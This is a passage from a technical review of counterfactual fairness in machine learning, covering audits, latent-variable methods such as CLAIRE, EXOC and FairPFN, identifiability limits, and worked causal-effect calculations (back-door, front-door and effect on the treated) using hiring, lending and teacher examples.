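Makhlouf and colleagues applied the audit to a logistic regression trained on all the law school features, including race. As in the original study, predictions favoured white students, and the gap was widest between white and Black students. They then added a communities and crime dataset, which covers 1,994 American communities and includes features such as poverty, family income and divorce. The predictor estimates the rate of violent crime, and race is the protected attribute. Again the widest gap was between white and Black communities. The differences between white and Hispanic communities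 and between white and Asian communities were so small that Makhlouf and colleagues consider the predictor fair for those comparisons.

The model in the second audit has a single latent variable that represents an individual's criminality, although each row of the data describes a whole community. Such a model can produce counterfactual communities, but the results are hard to interpret.

Makhlouf and colleagues judge fairness by whether the distributions of original and counterfactual predictions overlap. However, the two distributions could be identical even if changing race altered everyone's prediction, for example by raising half of the predictions and lowering the other half. Counterfactual fairness does not allow these individual changes, so an auditor should compare each person's original prediction with their counterfactual one, as the audit in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph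 Uncertainty* does for yes-or-no decisions.

### Learning the latent variables from data

Researchers have since tried to spare developers from writing the causal model by hand, which can introduce errors that make a predictor less fair. In an example from Ma and colleagues, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects what car a person buys. A developer who wrongly assumes that the car affects salary will treat the car as unaffected by race and use it as an input. In simulated data, a mistake of this kind raised the measured unfairness of a latent-variable predictor from 8.42 to 10.11 but lowered its prediction error from 1.34 to 1.30, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

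CLAIRE uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the record from it. The decoder also receives the person's race, and a training penalty pushes the codes towards the same distribution in every racial group. To create a counterfactual, CLAIRE gives the decoder the person's code with a different race. Another network then learns a representation of each person that hardly differs between the original and counterfactual records, and predicts the outcome from it. A further penalty reduces the network's reliance on features whose relation to the outcome varies between groups.

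Two assumptions replace the hand-built model. The first is that nothing causes the protected attribute. The second is that the same direct causes of the outcome imply the same distribution of outcomes in every group. The second rules out employers who pay equally qualified people differently because of race. It is also hard to reconcile with the law school model above, in which race directly affects the first-year grade, and which Ma and colleagues use as the ground truth when they test CLAIRE.

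Kusner and colleagues had already objected to an earlier fair autoencoder, and their objection applies here too. A statistical penalty on the code cannot replace a causal reason to think that the features arise from the code and the attribute as the decoder assumes. Ma and colleagues concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model.

*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) takes the causal graph as given and uses neural networks in place of the equations to generate counterfactuals. *CAD-VAE* (2025) warns that graph-based methods without precise domain knowledge can generate nonsense, such as a girl with a moustache. It uses an autoencoder with a separate code for what related attributes share, which is meant to learn those relations from the data.

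In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) present EXOC, a method that changes the causal graph by adding an auxiliary latent variable that causes both race and the outcome, and removing the direct arrow from race to the outcome. A control variable, tied to the auxiliary one by a penalty, lets the developer trade accuracy for fairness. On synthetic law school data, doubling the weight of this penalty raised the error from 0.875 to 0.909 and cut the measured unfairness from 4.49 to 1.34.

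The new graph is a substantial assumption because a common cause of race and grades, unlike an arrow from race to grades, cannot represent discrimination by the people who do the grading. To the extent that the auxiliary variable influences predictions, EXOC also relies on a cause of race, much like the lender who scores applicants by their mothers' race.

Ma and colleagues and Tian and colleagues tested their methods on the same law school data. Unfairness here is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the distributions of predictions under different races, which is zero if they coincide:

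| Predictor | Error (Ma and colleagues) | Unfairness (Ma and colleagues) | Error (Tian and colleagues) | Unfairness (Tian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade for everyone | 0.952 | 0 | 0.940 | 0 |
| All features | 0.896 | 259.7 | 0.883 | 574.0 |
| Race omitted | 0.909 | 39.1 | 0.917 | 48.7 |
| Hand-built latent variable | 0.932 | 4.31 | 0.904 | 5.34 |
| CLAIRE (adversarial version in Ma and colleagues) | 0.910 | 4.29 | 0.910 | 7.89 |
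| EXOC | not tested | not tested | 0.902 | 4.74 |

CLAIRE beats the hand-built model on accuracy and matches it on fairness in the earlier tests, but loses on both in the later ones. Ma and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with the hand-built law school model, while Tian and colleagues used an autoencoder, so the small differences in the last three rows are weak evidence of which method is fairer. The large drop from the ordinary predictors to all three fair ones is more convincing.

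Both teams also used the Adult dataset, which comes from the American census, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the hand-built fair predictor was right 74.5% of the time, the same as a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer. CLAIRE was right 78.0% of the time, and a predictor using all features 81.5%. Tian and colleagues report 72.7% for the hand-built predictor, 74.8% for EXOC and 72.4% for the constant predictor. A method can score very well on fairness in this dataset by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

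### A model trained on invented causal worlds

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, replaced the single causal model with about 1.5 million random ones. From each model, they generated a dataset in which a protected attribute affects the features and the outcome. They then removed every arrow leaving the attribute and regenerated the outcomes. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the second set of outcomes from the first dataset. Given a real dataset and the name of the protected attribute, the transformer makes predictions in one pass, without a causal graph or further training.

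The developer's assumptions are now contained in the collection of random models used for training. The network in effect averages over the causal explanations that fit the new data, giving more weight to those that were common in training. If the real mechanism is unlike the ones in the training models, the data may not reveal the mismatch. Every training model also has a yes-or-no protected attribute that no other variable causes. When Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on data that broke this rule, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. FairPFN could therefore provide little or no correction for a bank whose applicants' religion depends on their region.

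FairPFN performed well on synthetic data that met its assumptions. In 600 synthetic datasets with known causal models, it offered one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and causal effect 40% of the time, although it used only the data and some competing methods used the true causal quantities. It did worst on datasets with fewer than 250 people. On the law school and Adult data, changing the protected attribute altered the average prediction by less than 0.01, but it altered individual predicted probabilities by up to 0.05 in the law school data and up to 0.2 in Adult. These law school and Adult figures come from assumed causal graphs, as in the other studies. When FairPFN removed the effect of race from the law school predictions, it also made them more strongly correlated with sex, because it adjusts only for the attribute that the user names.

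### Using descendants without discarding them

In the same experiments, Robertson and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They predicted each person's outcome from their actual record and from their counterfactual one, then averaged the two predictions. On the synthetic data, this gave lower errors than training on latent variables and non-descendants. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a related method that combines learned representations of the two records before predicting. Averaging is counterfactually fair because a person and their counterfactual self have the same pair of records in opposite order, so both get the same average. It generalizes Silva's treatment of the disabled law school applicant. It requires a model that produces exact counterfactuals and, if the protected attribute has more than two values, a record for each value.

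*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* corrects an existing predictor f after training. The developer first estimates a latent quantity v, such as a student's ability, from the record. The corrected prediction for a student with features x and attribute a is

f₀(x, a) = Σ_{a′} w_{a′} F⁻¹_{v,a′}(F_{v,a}(f(x, a))),

where F_{v,a} gives a prediction's rank among members of group a with ability v, F⁻¹ turns a rank back into a prediction, and w_{a′} is the share of group a′ in the population. A woman whose predicted grade is higher than those of 80% of women with her ability gets the average of the grades at that rank among women and men of the same ability, weighted by the size of the two groups.

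The developer can also correct the predictions partially, by averaging the original and corrected ones. This leaves a quarter of the original unfairness, as the method measures it, and in the ideal case adds only a quarter of the squared error that full correction would add. Full correction takes a lot of data, because the guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size. Halving that limit takes about eight times as many people.

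All of this requires the record to determine v exactly and the developer to know how to calculate it. The law school results suggest that the method of calculation matters a lot. With a latent quantity from the hand-built Level 2 model, the correction raised the error by 5.4% and cut unfairness to 0.9% of its original level. A predictor that used only the latent quantity had an error 8.6% higher and 0.15% of the unfairness. With a latent quantity from an autoencoder, the correction raised the error by 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness.

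The change was greatest for an older method that gives the groups equal distributions of predictions and ignores ability. This method removed 91% of the unfairness when judged with the hand-built latent quantity, but made the unfairness 16.6 times as large when judged with the autoencoder's. Much of the reversal presumably comes from the choice of latent quantity, since the measure of unfairness compares only people with the same value of it.

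## Why data and a causal graph do not settle counterfactual fairness

Two causal models can share a graph, fit the same records and predict the same result for every experiment, yet a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one and not the other. A developer who wants to use descendants of the protected attribute therefore needs structural equations or latent variables as well as a graph.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

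A company interviews every job applicant and hires those who pass. Half of the applicants belong to a religious minority (A = 1) and half do not (A = 0). A coin toss, N, decides which of two interviewers each applicant meets, and nobody records the toss. The feature X is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the predictor is Ŷ = X.

In the first model, one interviewer passes everybody and the other fails everybody:

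X ← N.

In the second, one interviewer passes only members of the minority and the other passes only non-members, so that X = 1 exactly when A and N differ:

X ← 1 if A ≠ N, otherwise 0.

A and N are independent fair coins in both models, so each combination of religion and result describes a quarter of the applicants, and half of each religious group passes. An experiment on religion would not distinguish the models either. If everyone belonged to the minority, or nobody did, half would still meet each interviewer and half would pass in both models. Setting the interview result directly would fix Ŷ and leave religion a fair coin, again in both models.

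Now take a minority applicant who passed. In the first model, abduction gives N = 1, and the applicant would also have passed as a non-member. In the second, it gives N = 0, and the same interviewer would have failed the applicant as a non-member. Therefore

P(Ŷ_{A←0} = 1 | X = 1, A = 1) = 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

The other three combinations of religion and result work the same way, so changing religion changes no one's prediction in the first model and everyone's in the second.

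The two models have different graphs, because A does not appear in the first model's equation for X. But an auditor who could rule out the arrow from A to X would already know the answer to the fairness question. The problem also remains if both models include the arrow. Suppose the company has many interviewers. Some favour one religious group, some favour the other, and the rest ignore religion. If equal numbers of applicants meet interviewers who favour each group, half of each group passes and the graph is the same, whether 1% or 99% of applicants meet an interviewer who cares about religion.

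### The missing joint distribution

Each applicant has a result as a non-member and a result as a member, which makes four kinds of applicant:

| Result if A = 0 | Result if A = 1 | Share in the first model | Share in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pass | Pass | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fail | Pass | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pass | Fail | 0 | 1/2 |

*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) explains the problem by counting free numbers. The four shares must add up to 1, which leaves three. The pass rates for A = 0 and A = 1 fix two of them, and experiments on A only reproduce those rates, so one stays free. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a counterfactual distribution as a joint distribution across worlds, with the interventional distributions as its marginals. Many joint distributions have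 the same marginals.

Checking counterfactual fairness requires the joint distribution of an applicant's results under both religions, because the definition conditions on a feature that the attribute affects. The evidence X = 1 is the applicant's result under their actual religion, while the counterfactual prediction depends on the same applicant's result under the other religion. An experiment assigns each applicant one religion, so it shows only one of the two results. If the definition conditioned on religion alone, the pass rates would be enough, and both models would give 1/2.

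The same gap appears with numerical features. Silva considers a score that follows a bell curve in each group, and a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person is above their group's mean:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores under the two values of the attribute. If someone's actual prediction is z, their counterfactual prediction follows a bell curve with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the counterfactual prediction is also z, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, the actual score carries no information about the counterfactual one. If ρ = −1, a person one standard deviation above the mean would have been one below it under the other value of the attribute. Records determine μ and σ for each group but do not restrict ρ.

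Silva uses this example to dispute Rosenblatt and Witter's 2023 claim that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. The example also applies to the additive-error predictor in the law school study, which is counterfactually fair only if students' error terms would have been the same under another race or sex.

### When the graph is enough

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, look for exactly when identification fails in Markovian models. They let the auditor choose a profile Z containing some or all of the features. Under their condition, P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | Z = z, A = a) is identifiable only if Z contains no mediator, meaning a variable that is both a descendant of A and an ancestor of the prediction.

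To derive this, they join the graph of the actual world to the graph of the altered one. The two halves share their latent variables, and any variable that A does not affect appears only once. The joint distribution then splits into factors, and the question is which factors the records determine. Take a graph with one mediator M, such as the interview result, and one non-descendant C, such as age. If the profile contains only age, then

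P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | c, a) = Σ_{m′} P(y | a′, c, m′) P(m′ | a′, c).

Both factors come straight from the records of people with attribute a′. If the profile also contains the interview result m, the formula becomes

P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | c, m, a) = Σ_{m′} P(y | a′, c, m′) P(M_{A←a′} = m′ | c, m, a).

The first factor is the same as before. The second is the probability that the mediator would have been m′ under a′, given that it was in fact m under a. This probability depends on the mediator's joint behaviour under a and a′, which differs between the two interview models.

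The original definition conditions on all features, so if the predictor depends on any descendant of A, the profile contains a mediator and the identifiability condition fails. Assuming a Markovian model does not help, because hidden common causes are not the source of the problem. *PC-Fairness* (2019) lists conditioning on a profile as a separate source of non-identifiability, alongside hidden common causes and restricting an effect to certain causal paths.

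Wu, Zhang and Wu also state the converse, that the quantity is always identifiable when the profile contains no mediators, but this holds only if nothing in the profile carries information about an omitted mediator. Suppose the company sends a congratulatory letter to everyone who passes the interview, and the profile contains the letter instead of the interview result. The letter does not affect the prediction, so it is not a mediator, but it reveals the result. The two interview models then give opposite answers again. This problem does not arise when the profile contains every feature.

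Plečko and Bareinboim prove a stronger-sounding result, that neither the unit-level effect nor the feature-conditional effect is identifiable in a Markovian model with at least one mediator, even if the whole graph is known. They write that the measures behind counterfactual fairness are "never computable from observational data and the causal diagram".

The two results are consistent. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that a mediator exists and condition on all mediators, so their profile always contains one. Wu, Zhang and Wu also find that identification fails in that case. For people who share only non-descendants of the attribute, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the effect is identifiable under their standard assumptions. They also make an exception for "degenerate" cases in which no causal path connects the attribute to the outcome, so the effect must be zero. A predictor that uses only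 non-descendants is such a case, and the graph alone is enough to show that it is counterfactually fair.

Some datasets can also remove the ambiguity. If every non-member passed the interview, every minority applicant would also have passed had they been a non-member, at least in a Markovian model. "Never" should therefore be read as "not in general".

Data can prove some predictors unfair even when an effect is unidentifiable. Suppose 60% of non-members and 40% of members passed, and nothing confounded religion with the result. Some applicants' results must then depend on religion, whatever the joint distribution of their results with and without membership. Equal pass rates, however, would not prove a predictor fair.

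### What monotonicity, additive noise and linearity contribute

To identify the counterfactual, researchers add assumptions about how a person's features under one attribute relate to the same person's features under another. Plečko and Bareinboim mention monotonicity as one assumption that can make identification possible. For the interviews, it could mean that nobody would pass as a member of the minority but fail as a non-member. If 60% of non-members and 40% of members pass, then 40% of applicants must pass either way, 40% fail either way, and 20% pass only as non-members. A minority applicant who failed would therefore have passed as a non-member with probability 20/60, or one third.

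If the pass rates are equal, monotonicity rules out the second interview model and leaves only the first. But monotonicity requires that no interviewer favours the minority, and an auditor who suspects that opposite biases cancel out cannot simply assume that.

With numerical features, monotonicity of this kind gives only the direction of the change. In Silva's reply about the disabled law school applicant, it guarantees that the applicant's score would have been at least as high without the disability, but not how much higher. A stronger assumption is that everyone keeps their rank, so that a person who scores higher than 80% of their own group would also have scored higher than 80% of the other group. For a continuous score this determines the counterfactual value completely:

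X_{A←a′} = F_{a′}⁻¹(F_a(x)),

where F_a gives a score's rank in group a and F_{a′}⁻¹ turns a rank in group a′ back into a score. The formula can be computed from any dataset of continuous scores, which makes it easy to overrate. Silva points out that such a rank is a mathematical construct, and that being able to write a score as a function of it does not make it a real cause of the score.

Additive noise, the usual assumption in a fully specified model, has the form X = f(A) + U. It gives each person a single number U that stays the same whatever the attribute, so that

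X_{A←a′} = x + f(a′) − f(a).

The records do not determine f completely, because adding 3 to f and subtracting 3 from everyone's U would produce the same data. But the 3 cancels in f(a′) − f(a). *CAFE* (2026) proves more generally that, given some technical conditions, additive models with the same graph and the same data differ only by such constants, so they give the same counterfactual for each individual.

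Part of this assumption is testable. If the noise is independent of A, the scores must have the same spread and shape in every group, and an auditor can reject the model if they do not. The remaining part, that each person would keep their own U, is not testable. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with their company in which women perform better and an executive's bias favours men. They compare two equations for performance, with A = 1 for men:

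Performance ← −A + U

Performance ← −A + (−1)^A U

In the second equation, being male reverses the sign of U. Because U follows a bell curve centred on zero, the data look the same with or without the reversal. Consider a man who performs one unit better than the average man. The first equation implies that, as a woman, he would have performed one unit better than the average woman and had the same salary. The second implies that he would have performed one unit worse than the average woman and had a salary two units lower. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) uses a similar sign reversal to construct two models with the same observational distribution.

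The shared additive error solves this problem by making the counterfactuals identifiable. Linearity is often credited with this, but it is not enough, because average performance is a linear function of gender in both of these equations. Linearity makes the model simpler because each arrow then needs only one number. In X = βA + U, changing the attribute from a to a′ moves everyone's feature by β(a′ − a). Along a chain of linear equations the coefficients multiply, and the effects of separate paths add. If the attribute has two values and X has no other recorded causes, assuming linearity adds nothing to assuming additive error, because a straight line fits any two points.

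These assumptions also limit the forms discrimination can take. In the first section's employment example, changing a person's group changes the outcome only for qualified people who meet a prejudiced recruiter. This is compatible with monotonicity but not with additive noise, which would require the same shift for everyone.

Other kinds of information can replace an assumption about the form of the equations. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that counterfactuals are identifiable from ordinary data and data from two further environments, if the environments meet its invariance assumption. The auditor then has to justify that assumption instead of the form of the equations.

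### Unfalsifiable equations and competing models

Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable generally cannot refute a set of structural equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same observational or interventional distribution. The statistician Philip Dawid made a harsher version of this criticism in 2000. According to Silva, Dawid calls counterfactual assumptions metaphysical because no possible experiment could refute some of their most general implications.

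Kusner and colleagues reply that the assumptions should be explicit and provisional. A developer should first test whatever is testable, such as equal spread under additive noise. The rest of the model is a conjecture based on the best available knowledge, and the developer should revise it if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable. In the interview example, if the company started recording which interviewer each applicant met, the two models would predict different pass rates for each interviewer, either 0% or 100% in the first model and 50% in the second.

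They also argue that avoiding counterfactuals does not remove the assumptions. An auditor could require only that average predictions stay the same when everyone's attribute changes. The second interview model meets this requirement even though religion decides every applicant's result. An auditor who replies that effects do not cancel out this way in the real company has made "a counterfactual claim in disguise". This argument is a good reason to state the assumption openly, but it gives no reason to believe the assumption.

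Experts may still propose different models. In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues distinguish disputes about which arrows exist, how a feature divides into signal and noise, and which causal paths are unfair. They propose that a predictor be approximately fair in every competing model.

Fairness has to be approximate because each model adds its own constraints. In both interview models, a person's counterfactual record has the other religion, but the result stays the same in the first model and is reversed in the second. A predictor that is exactly fair in both must therefore give the same score to all four combinations of religion and result. Russell and colleagues note that, as the list of models grows, only predictors that give everyone the same score remain exactly fair in all of them.

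Their relaxed criterion allows a small gap. If a model determines each person's counterfactual features exactly, a predictor f must satisfy

|f(x, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε

for every record and every other value a′ of the attribute. If the counterfactual features are uncertain, the gap must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given the person's record. With a tolerance of 5 points, the company could give applicants who pass 5 points more than those who fail, regardless of religion. This would be exactly fair in the first model and within the tolerance in the second.

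To train such a predictor, a developer fits each causal model, uses it to generate counterfactual records for everyone in the dataset, and then minimises

average prediction error + λ Σ_j (average excess gap in model j).

The excess gap, max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| − ε), is the amount by which a gap exceeds the tolerance ε, and λ sets its weight. The developer chooses the smallest λ that brings the gaps within the tolerance. The finished predictor takes only a person's actual record as input, so it can be used on new applicants without inferring their latent variables.

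Russell and colleagues reject averaging over the models, though it might seem simpler, because the averaged prediction may be very unfair in one or more of them, and a regulator may ask about the worst case. In the interview example, a score of 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail is fair in the first model. In the second, a fair rule gives 100 to people for whom A and X differ and 0 to everyone else. The average of these two rules is unfair in both models, because a non-member who fails gets 0 but would have got 50 as a member of the minority.

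Russell and colleagues tested their method on Black and white students in the law school data, with the additive-error model and the latent-knowledge model as the competing causal models. Prediction error rose as they tightened the tolerance. They also predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data, using two models that differ in whether a defendant's criminal record and type of crime directly affect the COMPAS risk score. Even with a small δ, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant answer, and they approached the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier as ε grew. In both tests, however, they required the tolerance to hold for only 95% of people, not for everyone as the definition requires.

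The protection also covers only the models on the list. The two interview models happen to be extremes, so a predictor that stays within the tolerance in both also does so for any mixture of fair and biased interviewers. With many features and several latent variables, developers will rarely know that they have covered the extremes. Two models from the same research group, such as those in the law school test, may share a mistake.

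### Auditing a predictor and designing one

The lack of identifiability affects auditors and developers differently. An auditor has to take the decision process as it is. If that process uses mediators, the auditor can measure its counterfactual unfairness only by adding assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim ask whether counterfactual fairness can detect bias in any practical setting. They consider assuming a full causal model "orders of magnitude stronger" than assuming a graph, since it may require knowing decision-makers' intentions or how a company's internal systems work.

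That objection is most serious for human decisions. An auditor of software can run the predictor on any record, including an invented one, to find out how it would respond to each possible value of a mediator. The auditor still does not know how the person's features would have changed. An auditor of human decisions usually has to model both the change in features and the decision-maker's response. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities because they are usually not identifiable, even with the true graph.

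A developer, by contrast, can choose what the predictor uses and so can avoid the problem by leaving out every descendant of the protected attribute. This is not possible if the developer wants to use information from mediators. Under the additive equation, the fair input is U = performance + A. Under the equation with the sign reversal, it is U = (−1)^A (performance + A), which ranks the men in the opposite order. The developer has to choose between these inputs, but the company's records fit both equations equally well.

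## Total effect and the effect of treatment on the treated

An auditor who cannot defend a full causal model can ask about groups instead of individuals. The total effect compares the predictions people would get if everyone had one value of the protected attribute with those they would get if everyone had another:

TE_{a,a′}(y) = P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y) − P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y).

Each term describes an intervention on the whole population, so P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y) means the same as P(Ŷ = y | do(A=a)). A predictor satisfies this criterion if the difference is zero for every prediction y and every pair of values a and a′. The effect is "total" because it includes every causal path from the attribute to the prediction, direct or through mediators.

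The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) makes the same comparison only among people who actually have the value a:

ETT_{a,a′}(y) = P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a).

The term "effect of treatment on the treated" comes from medicine and the evaluation of public programmes. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives the example of a government that is considering closing a job-training programme and wants to know how much its trainees would lose. Comparing them with the general public would be misleading, because people who enrol differ in their needs and qualities. The corresponding fairness question is how much belonging to a minority changes the predictions made about its members.

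Only the second term of the ETT is hypothetical, since the first is the observed P(Ŷ = y | A = a). In the bank example, members of the religious minority have a mean score of 46 and would average 51 if they belonged to the majority, so their religion lowers their mean by 5 points. The total effect is also 5 points, because the bank's equation subtracts the same amount from anyone in the minority, but the two measures can differ widely.

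### Computing the total effect from records

A back-door path is a path between the attribute and the prediction that starts with an arrow pointing into the attribute. In the teacher-firing example from the first section, the confounder creates the back-door path class ← neighbourhood → firing.

A set of recorded variables C meets the back-door criterion if no member of C is a descendant of A and C blocks every back-door path. To derive the formula for the total effect, start by averaging over the values of C:

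P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | do(a), c) P(c | do(a)).

Because A does not affect C, P(c | do(a)) is just P(c). And because no back-door path remains open among people with the same c, observing A = a among them gives the same distribution of predictions as setting it, so P(y | do(a), c) = P(y | a, c). The result is the formula already used for the teachers, called the back-door formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c).

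For 1,000 teachers, the figures of Makhlouf and colleagues work out as follows:

| Neighbourhood and class | Teachers | Fired |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, weak class | 400 | 4 |
| Poor, strong class | 100 | 2 |
| Rich, weak class | 100 | 25 |
| Rich, strong class | 400 | 27 |

The system fires 29 of the 500 teachers with weak classes and 29 of the 500 with strong classes, or 5.8% of each group. Under intervention, the firing rate is 13% with weak classes and 4.375% with strong ones, so the total effect is 8.625 percentage points.

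Inverse propensity weighting gives the same numbers. It divides each person's weight by the probability that someone with their value of C has their value of A. A teacher in a rich neighbourhood has a 20% chance of a weak class, so each teacher there who has one counts five times. A teacher with a weak class in a poor neighbourhood counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of firings is 25 × 5 + 4 × 1.25 = 130 per 1,000. The 25 firings in rich neighbourhoods account for 125 of the 130, so a few more or fewer of them would change the estimate a lot. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that the method becomes unstable when some of these probabilities are small.

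*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) names the two assumptions that usually justify such calculations. Unconfoundedness means that people with the same recorded features do not differ in any other way that affects both the attribute and the outcome. Overlap means that every combination of the attribute and those features can occur.

Given overlap, the total effect of A is always identifiable in a Markovian model, because the parents of A satisfy the back-door criterion. Every back-door path leaves A through one of its parents, so adjusting for the parents blocks it, and no parent can be a descendant of A.

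An unobserved common cause of A and Ŷ can defeat identification. If the bank does not record region, the original equation for its scores, Ŷ ← 60 − 5A + U₂, has a rival:

Ŷ ← 60 − 11A + U₂,

where U₂ averages −3 in the minority, instead of −9, and still +3 in the majority. Both equations give mean scores of 46 and 63, and if U₂ has the same spread and shape in both groups, the records match completely. Yet religion lowers scores by 5 points in one model and by 11 in the other. Makhlouf and colleagues describe this graph, in which A affects Ŷ and the two share a hidden cause, as the simplest in which the total effect is not identifiable.

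If the predictor is software, an unrecorded variable can affect the prediction only through the features that the software reads. An auditor should therefore look for unrecorded variables that affect both the attribute and those features.

### The front-door formula

A hidden common cause does not always prevent identification. Suppose that religion affects loan approval only by affecting whether an applicant has a steady job. Region, which nobody records, affects religion and approval but not employment. A quarter of applicants belong to the minority, and the records show:

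| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Has a steady job | 40% | 80% |
| Approved, with a steady job | 50% | 70% |
| Approved, without a steady job | 10% | 30% |

An auditor can now find the effect of religion in two stages. Nothing confounds religion with employment, so P(z | do(a)) = P(z | a), where Z is the mediator, employment. Region does confound employment with approval, but only along the path employment ← religion ← region → approval, and adjusting for religion blocks it:

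P(y | do(z)) = Σ_{a*} P(y | z, a*) P(a*).

Combining the stages gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | a) Σ_{a*} P(y | z, a*) P(a*).

The inner sum runs over every value a* of the attribute, regardless of the value a that the intervention sets. Here it gives an approval rate of 65% if everyone has a steady job and 25% if nobody does. The bank would approve 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 25% = 41% of applicants if everyone belonged to the minority, and 57% if nobody did. The total effect is 16 points. The gap in the records is 36 points, with approval rates of 26% and 62%.

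In their survey, Makhlouf and colleagues print the formula without the inner sum, as Σ_z P(y | z, a) P(a) P(z | a). That expression simplifies to P(y, a), the share of the population that has attribute a and gets prediction y. For the minority, it would give 6.5% instead of 41%. Their formula for a more complicated graph includes the inner sum.

The front-door conditions are hard to meet. All of the attribute's influence must pass through the recorded mediator, no back-door path may link the attribute to the mediator, and the attribute must block every back-door path from the mediator to the prediction. In the loan example, a region with few jobs would violate the second condition. For other graphs, Pearl's do-calculus provides three rules for rewriting expressions about interventions as expressions about records. Makhlouf and colleagues report that the rules are complete, meaning that if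 they cannot identify an effect from the graph and records, no other method can.

### From the total effect to the effect on the treated

If the attribute has two values, the total effect and the records together determine the ETT. Write y_{a′} for the event that a person's prediction would be y if their attribute were a′. Then

P(y_{a′}) = P(y_{a′} | a) P(a) + P(y_{a′} | a′) P(a′).

People who already have the value a′ would get their actual prediction, so the last term is P(y | a′) P(a′), or P(y, a′). Rearranging gives

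P(y_{a′} | a) = [P(y_{a′}) − P(y, a′)] / P(a).

Teachers with weak classes have a firing rate of 0.058. With strong classes, their rate would have been (0.04375 − 0.029) / 0.5 = 0.0295, so their ETT is 0.0285. Teachers with strong classes would have had a firing rate of (0.13 − 0.029) / 0.5 = 0.202 with weak classes, which is 0.144 higher than their actual rate of 0.058.

| | Firing rate with weak classes | Firing rate with strong classes | Effect of a weak class |
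|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who have weak classes | 5.8% | 2.95% | 2.85 points |
| Teachers who have strong classes | 20.2% | 5.8% | 14.4 points |
| All teachers | 13% | 4.375% | 8.625 points |

The effects differ fivefold because most teachers with strong classes work in rich neighbourhoods, where the system penalises a weak class heavily. The total effect is the average of the two effects, weighted by group size.

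Makhlouf and colleagues also obtain 0.202, which they write as P(y_{a₁} | a₀). They first define A = 0 as a weak class, but in this calculation a₀ means a strong one. Their number is right for teachers with strong classes, but a reader who keeps the original labels would apply it to teachers with weak classes, for whom the correct value is 0.0295.

The ETT also explains why the observed firing rates are equal. Teachers with weak classes mostly work in poor neighbourhoods, where the system fires few people, so if they had strong classes, 2.95% of them would be fired, compared with 5.8% of the teachers who actually have strong classes. This spurious effect of −2.85 points exactly offsets the 2.85 points that weak classes add to their firing rate.

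### A counterfactual that conditions on little

The ETT is a counterfactual quantity because it concerns what would have happened to people with one value of the attribute if they had had another. Shpitser and Pearl note that it therefore combines two worlds, while the total effect needs only one at a time. If a school district assigned classes at random, the firing rates alone would show the total effect, but not how the teachers who would normally have had weak classes differ from the rest.

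For an attribute with two values, the identity above makes the ETT identifiable whenever the total effect is. This does not extend to an attribute with three or more values, such as race, because the population average then includes a separate unknown for each group that does not have the value a′, and one equation cannot determine them all. Shpitser and Pearl give a graph in which the total effect is identifiable and the ETT is not, where a recorded variable shares one hidden cause with the attribute and another with the outcome. Models that show this difference must give the attribute at least three values, since the identity rules it out for two.

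If C meets the back-door criterion, the problem disappears. Shpitser and Pearl prove that

P(y_{a′} | a) = Σ_c P(y | a′, c) P(c | a).

This formula differs from the back-door formula only in weighting the values of C by their shares in the group with attribute a instead of the whole population. For teachers with weak classes, of whom 80% work in poor neighbourhoods, it gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6.75% = 2.95%, as before. The ETT, like the total effect, is therefore always identifiable in Markovian models, however many values the attribute has. The overlap requirement is also weaker, since it applies only to values of C that occur in the group with attribute a.

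The ETT can be identifiable with hidden common causes too. In the front-door graph, it follows from

P(y_{a′} | a) = Σ_z P(y | z, a) P(z | a′).

In the loan example, 42% of minority applicants (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) would have got a loan had they been members of the majority, compared with the 26% who did. More generally, Shpitser and Pearl show that the records identify the ETT unless a chain of hidden common causes connects the attribute to one of its direct effects. This condition covers only variables that can influence the prediction.

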